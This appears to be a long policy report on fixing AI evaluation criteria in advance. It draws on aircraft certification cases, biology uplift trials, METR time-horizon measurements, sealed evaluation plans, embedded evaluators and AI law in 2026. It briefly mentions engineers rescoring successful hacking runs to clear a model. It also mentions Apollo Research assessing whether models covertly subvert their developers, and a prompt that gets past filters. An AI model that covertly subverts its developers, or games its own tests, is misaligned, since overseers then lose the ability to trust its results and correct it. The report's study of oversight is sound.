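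Suppose a system fails only if two sensors fail in the same hour, and each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion hours, which is rare enough even for a catastrophic effect. With only one sensor, the system would fail ten thousand times too often for such an effect. The calculation doesn't apply if the same ice can block both sensors, because the failures are then not independent.

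The company generally has to trace individual failures through a system only if it classifies their effects as hazardous or catastrophic.

### The Airbus A380 wing

A wing must withstand its limit load, the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent bending. It must also withstand its ultimate load, usually 1.5 times the limit load, without breaking. Airbus tested an A380 wing in France in February 2006. The wing had already passed at limit load, according to AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006), but it broke before reaching ultimate load. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reported that it failed at 1.45 times limit load, 3.3 per cent short of the target, after bending more than 24 feet. Airbus's head of engineering said only that the wing broke between 1.45 and 1.5 times limit load.

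Airbus kept the 1.5 requirement but proposed to meet it with different evidence. In March, Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority owner, said the test "will not be redone", according to Flight International. He said the company had enough evidence that the wing was good, though it might need minor local reinforcement. European and American regulators certified the A380 that December without a second full test. The case for the final wing therefore depended on calculations informed by the first test and on strengthening the weak area.

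This was a reasonable substitute because the test had shown where the wing broke and at roughly what load. Engineers could compare that with their computer model, correct the model and work out how much metal to add. The wing needed at most 3.4 per cent more strength. But the test had ended at the first break, so engineers had only the model to tell them whether another part would have broken at, say, 1.48 times limit load.

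Airbus had an interest in avoiding a second test, which would have meant breaking another set of wings. Larch's engineers had a similar interest in the outcome when they rescored two successful hacking runs as failures and cleared their model. But Airbus needed regulators to accept its new evidence before the wing could be certified. The failure was also public, and the required load stayed the same.

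### The Boeing 787 battery

Boeing applied for the 787's certificate in March 2003. The next year it told the FAA it wanted to install rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, which no airliner had yet carried as permanent equipment. The FAA decided its battery rules were inadequate and issued nine special conditions in September 2007. One condition prohibited "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", which engineers call thermal runaway.

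On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another battery failed during a flight in Japan, and the FAA grounded the US fleet. The table compares Boeing's prediction with the NTSB's figures and a later count by the Japan Transport Safety Board.

| | Battery events | Flight hours | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's prediction | | | About 1 in 10 million hours |
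| By mid-January 2013 | 2 | Under 52,000 | More than 1 in 26,000 hours |
| Later count | 3 | Under 250,000 | More than 1 in 83,000 hours |

If Boeing's prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in the first 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000.

The prediction came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. If all of them had run continuously for two years, that record would have been enough to support the predicted rate for an eight-cell battery, provided flying was no harder on the cells than industrial use. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the two uses.

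Boeing also had to consider whether damage from a short circuit inside one cell could spread to others. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a prototype battery. The cell released smoke, but the neighbouring cells only warmed up. Boeing concluded from this single test and the industrial record that the damage would stay within one cell. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), Boeing and the FAA believed that only overcharging could cause the kind of runaway the special condition prohibited. The certification plan therefore did not include a test for internal short circuits.

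GS Yuasa's nail test had been too easy. The company had run it well below the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70 °C and without the electrical grounding the battery would have on the aircraft. When the NTSB repeated the test at 70 °C, thermal runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators saw it spread in two of their three tests.

The special condition was sound, because it prohibited what happened in Boston. The mistakes were in the predicted failure rate and the choice of tests, both of which Boeing had settled before the aircraft entered service. The FAA had approved the relevant version of the certification plan in January 2007, three months before it proposed the special conditions. No document then linked each condition to the hazards, assumptions and tests that were supposed to satisfy it. The NTSB thought such links would probably have revealed the missing test,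 and recommended that the FAA train its engineers to look for them.

Boeing's redesign put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft, so a burning battery should not endanger the passengers. This approach relied less on predicting how a cell would fail.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, certified in March 2017, was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. A company that changes an existing design can often leave the unaffected parts under older rules, so the MAX had to meet rules from different decades. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for changed designs, but that the procedure did not adequately examine how the changes worked together.

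One change was software called MCAS. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing originally limited this movement to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of the MCAS software as "major". KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, found that Boeing had considered the 2.5-degree stabilizer movement in its hazard assessment but had tested only 0.6 degrees in the simulator. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance, and that repeated activations would be no worse than one. Because the classification was only "major", Boeing did not have to trace the individual failures that could trigger MCAS, and it could let the software rely on a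 single sensor.

False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. On the Lion Air flight, the recorder showed a force of 103 pounds on the control column, above the regulatory limit of 75.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA.

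JATR found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment to say that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The FAA also received the hazard analysis too late to influence the design. According to The Columbian's account of an inspector general's report, FAA test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment said he did not. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new, but a reviewer who knew about MCAS could still have been assessing the earlier, weaker version.

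If the FAA had required Boeing to reopen the hazard assessment whenever it gave MCAS more power, Boeing would have had to repeat the simulator tests with MCAS moving the stabilizer 2.5 degrees. Repeating only the paperwork might not have changed the hazard classification, because Boeing had already considered the larger movement and was relying on pilots to correct it. The new tests would also have needed ordinary airline pilots, a false sensor reading and the many alarms it set off.

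### What an AI developer could copy

Larch could use a dated certification basis with a much shorter time limit. It might fix its evaluation plan when training starts and let the plan expire after six months. If the model was not ready by then, Larch would have to adopt the current tests. This would stop it from choosing easier tests after a bad result and would retire old tests automatically. However, Larch would still write the next tests itself and could make them easier.

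Special conditions would let Larch deal with a new ability without changing its existing pass rules. If a model unexpectedly learned to control laboratory robots, for example, Larch could add a condition about robots. The 787 shows that Larch should then derive the test from that condition and record the assumptions under which a pass would mean the model was safe.

The lesson of MCAS applies most directly, because developers often give a model new powers after testing it. Suppose Larch clears a model that can read a customer's files, and its product team later lets the model delete files and send emails. The model's test scores are the same, but its mistakes can now do more damage. Larch's plan could list the tools, permissions and running time assumed in the tests, and require Larch to suspend the clearance if any of them grew. The plan could exempt trivial changes, as the NRC proposes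 to do for reactor designs.

Larch would find it harder to copy what Airbus did after its wing broke. Engineers can calculate how much stronger added metal makes a wing, but nobody can reliably calculate how much safer another week of safety training makes a model. If Larch's model narrowly failed a hacking test, Larch would have to retrain it and run the test again, preferably on new tasks.

The one-in-a-billion scale is even less suitable. It works best for parts that fail randomly and independently. A flaw in a model is present in every copy, and attackers search for it. A prompt that gets past Larch's filters might turn up only once in a billion ordinary conversations, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Even in aircraft, the scale does little to measure the risk of software design mistakes. In both crashes, MCAS responded to a false reading as Boeing had designed it to.

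## Whether AI risk science is ready for thresholds fixed in advance

Aircraft engineers can set the load a wing must bear years in advance because they know how to measure load and what happens when a wing breaks. Anthropic thinks the science of AI risk has not reached that point. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and lets them choose the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may then disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time.

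### The grey zone

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that each threshold would give a clear signal. When a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards, and the evidence would help persuade governments and rivals to act too. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests alone were not enough to show that the risk was high.

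Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this the grey zone and expects developers to stay in it for a long time. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could come early enough to protect the public and late enough to convince everyone else. A company that sets its threshold at the near edge of the grey zone must take costly measures that outsiders may consider alarmist, while one that sets it at the far edge can keep releasing models that it cannot show to be safe.

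Karnofsky also warns that a badly chosen commitment can misdirect effort. Anthropic's work on ASL-3 security focused on a few measures, especially limits on how much data can leave its network. He considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that it led the company to neglect many small, dull improvements.

Unclear test results are a bigger problem when a company uses thresholds to persuade others than when it uses them to govern itself. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when the evidence was unclear, but it could not use the same evidence to make a convincing case for government action.

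### The Active Site laboratory trial

Better experiments might shrink the grey zone, but they are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that model the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and leading AI models that lacked the usual safety filters.

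The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI models | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before participants started work, and the full analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. Readers therefore know that the planned comparison found no detectable benefit. A researcher without a plan could have led with the last row, the only statistically significant one.

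The trial did not rule out an effect of AI on success. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later, unplanned analysis, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored.

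Whether this result is unclear depends partly on the limit. Both intervals lie below 2.8, the lower limit Anthropic had used for written plans, but both include 1.5, the factor Larch derived from its invented attack figures. A limit for written plans may not suit laboratory work, but a developer's choice of threshold still affects the width of its grey zone. Testing a strict limit can also require a large trial. If 6.6 per cent of unaided novices succeed and a model gives no help, Larch would need about 1,350 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a factor of 1.5.

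New models also came out before the researchers could publish. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave this delay as one reason why a laboratory trial it had supported left the question open. It did not name the trial, but Hong and colleagues thank several Anthropic staff for help with their design.

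A quicker test gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The two studies do not contradict each other, since answering these problems requires no laboratory skills. But a developer that has not said which kind of test it will rely on could cite either one.

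### Harder measurements in 2026

Measurement has become difficult even in software, where a program can often check the answer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

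To measure longer horizons, evaluators need longer tasks and must time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. With few long tasks, the estimates become imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Larch had promised stricter security at 40 hours, that estimate would not show whether the model had reached the threshold.

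Time horizon estimates also depend on the analysis, especially for recent models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but had a smaller effect on earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any one model's horizon.

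The same proportional increase in task length can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If Larch promised to retest whenever the horizon doubled, the amount of real progress between tests would vary.

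Scores on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones. The extrapolation and differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap, but it is far too large for a developer to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of everyday work.

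Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress is also hard to apply, even though the trend is steadier than the level. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw for its October assessment had several plausible interpretations. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put the speed-up at about twofold but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI had multiplied the pace by 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power 0.8). The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range. Anthropic's threshold requires, among other things, twice the pace expected without AI's help, so the best estimate fell just short of it, but the range extended well above it.

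### The case for fixing criteria anyway

None of this shows that a developer should choose its criteria after seeing the results. Gelman and Loken argue that noisy evidence leaves more room for interpretation. Karnofsky concedes that the worry that vague policies allow motivated reasoning is "fair as far as it goes". Hong and colleagues badly misjudged how many novices would succeed, but their plan still let readers distinguish the comparison they had promised from the ones they added later.

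The two sides also disagree partly because they have different time periods in mind. Anthropic says that it cannot specify far in advance which tests will be decisive, but an evaluation plan for one model only has to last weeks or months. For example, Anthropic published the limits for its written-plan trial three months before it released Opus 4. Immature science is a weak reason to leave next month's pass rule open, even though it is a good reason not to fix the tests for a 2028 model now.

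Uncertainty can also justify a wider margin. Barnett and Thiergart argue that because tests show only the minimum a model can do, protections must cover more than evaluators have seen, though nobody can be certain how much more. The main disagreement is over how much of a burden such a margin imposes. If a measure doubles every 3.6 months, acting at a third of the dangerous level means acting almost six months earlier. During those months, Larch would have to block some harmless biology questions if it responded with a filter, or might lose its place among the leading developers if it stopped training. Karnofsky fears that imposing large burdens for small reductions in risk would turn people against safety policies generally.

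Some people at the leading companies want numerical limits despite these problems. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and developers can calculate it precisely.

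Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but identified three drawbacks. Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall ability. Developers can also shift the figure by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit on loss could lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Like xAI's limit on dishonesty, a loss limit would be easy to check but only loosely connected to the harm. Kaplan proposed combining several measures and sharing data with other companies, so the disagreement is mainly about what to measure.

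Older industries adopted limits before the science was complete. American regulators set interim limits for reactor cooling and soon replaced them, but kept the replacements in force long after research had shown them to be outdated. Provisional limits can therefore be useful, but someone has to make sure they are revised as knowledge improves.

### Designs between a fixed number and none

Suppose Larch gets the pooled result from the Active Site trial, a factor of 1.42 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and has to decide about its filters. The table shows how four partial commitments would affect that decision.

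| What Larch fixed beforehand | What follows from the result |
|---|---|
| The plan, but no pass mark | Everyone accepts the estimate, but managers still decide whether it is acceptable |
| A range: clear the model if the whole interval is below 1.2, restrict it if the whole interval is above 2 | Neither condition holds, so there is no verdict |
| A response to an unclear result | The filters stay on while Larch runs a better trial |
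| A review in six months | There is no verdict yet, but Larch must reconsider its rule on that date |

A plan without a numerical threshold prevents arguments about who took part and how to score them. It suits a new measure whose normal values nobody knows yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power, without setting a limit on any of them. Such figures could help developers choose limits later, but they do not require anyone to act now.

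A range reflects poor evidence better than a single number does, but it only marks out the grey zone. Larch still has to say what happens when a result falls inside it. If an unclear result allows a release, Larch benefits from running a small, noisy trial, whereas keeping the filters on would give it a reason to pay for a more informative one. Larch should also define "unclear" before the trial, for example as an interval that includes 1.5 or a success rate below 10 per cent among unaided novices. The Active Site trial would have met both conditions.

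This works well for filters, as Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 suggests. It works less well for protection against theft by states, because Larch might have to halt its work for years while the evidence stayed unclear. Smaller steps would help, and Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with lighter requirements, below its automated AI research threshold. If the only response left is a long pause, a default cannot avoid the dispute over whether a company should stop while its rivals continue.

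A review date keeps Larch from relying on old results, but six months would have been too short for a trial that took almost eight months to run and publish. Larch would need quicker tests for the regular reviews and an extra review whenever a long study ended. The existing rule should also stay in force if a review ends without a decision, because otherwise Larch could escape the rule by failing to agree on a new one.

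### Evidence or convenience?

These designs all let Larch change its criteria, and a company can usually find a respectable reason to loosen them. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits. He quotes Anthropic's promise to try to avoid weakening its safety goals merely "because we simply can't execute". Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but a good record would show them what the company knew when it changed its criteria.

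After the sessions ended, Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They explained that they had given participants too little DNA, and they set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning who had used AI, so they could not have chosen either one to favour a group, and they disclosed both in the paper.

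An AI developer can rarely be blind in this way, because it knows which verdict would let it launch. Its record therefore has to contain more. For each change, Larch could publish the date, the old and new wording, the evidence for it, every relevant score its proposers had seen, and the verdict under both versions.

Suppose Larch raises its limit on network break-ins from 20 to 30 per cent. The evidence supports the change if a study has shown that Larch's test networks are much easier than real ones and nobody has yet tested the new model. If the only new information is that the model scored 24 per cent, Larch more likely raised the limit so that the model would pass. Sometimes the study and the score will arrive in the same week, and nobody could tell, even from a complete record, which one prompted the change. In such cases, Larch could apply the new limit only from the next model onwards.

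The direction of a change is another clue to whether it was made for convenience. The proposed American limits on reactor cladding would have made compliance harder, so convenience is an unlikely explanation for them, but it could explain why Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before first applying it. Loosening a rule can be justified, since some tests are too strict. Larch can prepare for that by stating in its plan what would prove a test too strict. For example, it could promise to lower a laboratory success mark only if its own biologists failed to reach it in three out of four attempts.

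## Who keeps the plan and checks it

Larch's promise about its laboratory success mark means little if Larch can rewrite the promise. Most safety frameworks have this weakness. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". A developer can give up some of this control by letting someone else hold the plan, hold the tests or penalise departures from the plan.

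### Places to keep a plan

| Device | What the developer hands over | Who can read it | What happens after a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public change log | Each version of its policy, with reasons for changes | Anyone | Critics can object, but the new rule stands |
| Public registry | A dated evaluation plan | Anyone, at once or after a delay | Readers can compare the plan with the results |
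| Plan held by an evaluator | The full plan, including secret tests | The evaluator | The evaluator reports it, if its contract allows |
| Sealed plan | A cryptographic fingerprint of the plan | Nobody, until the developer opens the plan | The altered plan no longer matches the fingerprint |
| Tests held by outsiders | Access to the model | The evaluator | The developer cannot alter the test but can ignore the result |
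| Reporting standard | A report with prescribed entries | Anyone | Readers can see which entries are missing |

A change log is the weakest of these, because it only records what the developer has already decided. Anthropic's log dates every version since 2023 and links to redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for version 3.0, in which the company dropped its pause commitment. That version was a complete rewrite, so a redline would be hard to read. A list of the old commitments, each labelled as kept, changed or dropped, would have helped readers more. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so critics may get no advance notice.

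A registry helps only if somebody compares the plan with the results, as the audit of medical trials showed. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what an AI developer could disclose before a training run begins, including the expected computing power, the model's expected abilities, whether these will approach a threshold, who will test the model and how many weeks the testers will have. The developer could give sensitive details only to its government.

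Some of these entries can be used to check others. A company that plans a much larger training run but forecasts no new abilities would have to explain why. Later, outsiders could see whether the testers got the time they were promised. But Belfield's list does not include a pass rule, so Larch could disclose everything on it and still decide afterwards what counted as dangerous.

### Sealing a secret plan

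Larch cannot publish its hacking tasks without spoiling them, but it can publish a hash of the plan, which works like a fingerprint. A standard program such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string, or to create a second file with the same string. Larch could post the string in May, test its model in July and give the plan to an auditor in August. If the auditor runs the program and gets the same string, Larch has not altered the plan since May.

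Larch could still cheat by sealing several plans. Suppose it seals five, each with a different limit on the share of test networks the model can break into and still be cleared: 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent. The model breaks into 22 per cent, and Larch opens only the plan with the 25 per cent limit. To prevent this, an outside body could number the fingerprints and accept only one for each model. That body should also hold a copy of the plan or set a date for opening it, because otherwise Larch could leave it sealed after a bad result.

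A short plan may also be easy to guess. If outsiders know everything in the plan except the pass mark, and the mark is a whole number from 0 to 60, they can compute all 61 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. Larch can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file. Larch should also seal the pass rule and the tasks separately, so that it can publish the rule after the decision and still reuse the tasks.

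A fingerprint, like any date stamp, cannot show whether Larch had already run the tests or whether the plan is any good.

### Outside tests and reporting standards

If an evaluator writes and keeps the tasks, Larch cannot train its model on them or leave out the ones the model does well on. But when the model runs on Larch's servers, Larch may be able to read each task as it arrives, so the evaluator may have to write new ones every time. The evaluator should also seal its own plan, because it chooses how to score answers and how hard to work on elicitation, and it may want to be invited back.

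Outside tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the attack supports it.

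Reporting standards address a different problem: readers often cannot tell what a developer did. Under the STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues, a developer would report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs. It would also state how long its staff had before release to interpret the results, and whether they disagreed about them. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

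The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and it measures the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer also seems able to satisfy its question about preregistration by truthfully answering "no". A developer could therefore write an excellent report about a test whose pass mark it chose after seeing the results.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

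In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive such access. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports.

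On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements whose terms are best documented. Those terms are described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

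| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | The company's risks and its assessment of them | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
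| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may reveal | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | How redactions limited its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how redactions affected its conclusions |

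METR's terms at Anthropic used to be much weaker. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. For the review of automated research that followed in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had included a similar statement after a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot's four-week assessment window was also published, which makes it harder to swap in a more convenient model later.

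Readers who know that a report has been redacted still cannot check the missing evidence. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company's research speed. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the missing information, which was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". At OpenAI, Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question OpenAI's executives, but this arrangement does not give anyone outside the organisation access to the evidence.

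Critics thought OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that the assessors had narrow assignments and could not read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

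Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

None of the published terms described here sets a pass rule or ties a release to the outcome. Apollo Research comes closest by naming four claims it will assess. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would disprove. Another is that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion, but this claim does not specify how strong the evaluations must be or whether one success in ten thousand attempts would count. METR, by contrast, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and revise its searches as it goes. This suits looking for unknown failures, but it leaves METR free to decide afterwards how serious they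 are.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This is a good reason not to treat an embedded evaluator's report as a certificate. It is also a reason for developers to write down more precise claims, since evaluators can only check claims that someone has made.

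Anthropic's policy provides for two other outside checks. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Formal external reviewers of a Risk Report must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they also judge whether the report's redactions were reasonable. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board completes its own.

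### The law in December 2026

Unlike an evaluator under contract, governments can punish a developer that ignores its own rules. The European Union and California have laws in force, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Must the developer set thresholds in advance? | May it change them after seeing results? | What must it disclose about a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as measurable risk tiers | Yes | What changed and why, to the AI Office within five business days |
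| California's SB 53 | It must publish how it defines and assesses them | Yes | The new text and a justification, to the public within 30 days if the change is material |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Yes | As in California |

**The EU Code of Practice.** The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory commits to setting acceptance criteria based on measurable risk tiers, which are defined by a model's capabilities and include at least one tier the model has not reached. The criteria must also explain how the signatory will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. Tiers are required for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control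 and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk.

The duty to define a tier not yet reached resembles Anthropic's promise to write the tests for the next safety level early, which it dropped in March 2025. But a tier falls short of a finished test, and the Code lets each signatory choose where to set it. The signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission about a model covered by the rules, so the tiers should normally exist before release. The signatory can still revise them after testing.

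The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that loosened a tier to suit a result would therefore have to defend the change to the AI Office. The public might learn little about it, because the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

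**California's SB 53** has applied since 1 January 2026. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a frontier model must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state sets no risk thresholds and does not require companies to make theirs numerical. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

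On its face, the 30-day rule would let Larch loosen a limit on launch day and publish the new wording, with its reasons, four weeks later. Anthropic's promise to publish changes by the day they take effect is stricter. The duty to comply may also not cover the most detailed commitments, because companies can write a separate document to meet the law's requirements. OpenAI has done so, and Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". Even where the duty applies, vague wording weakens it, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

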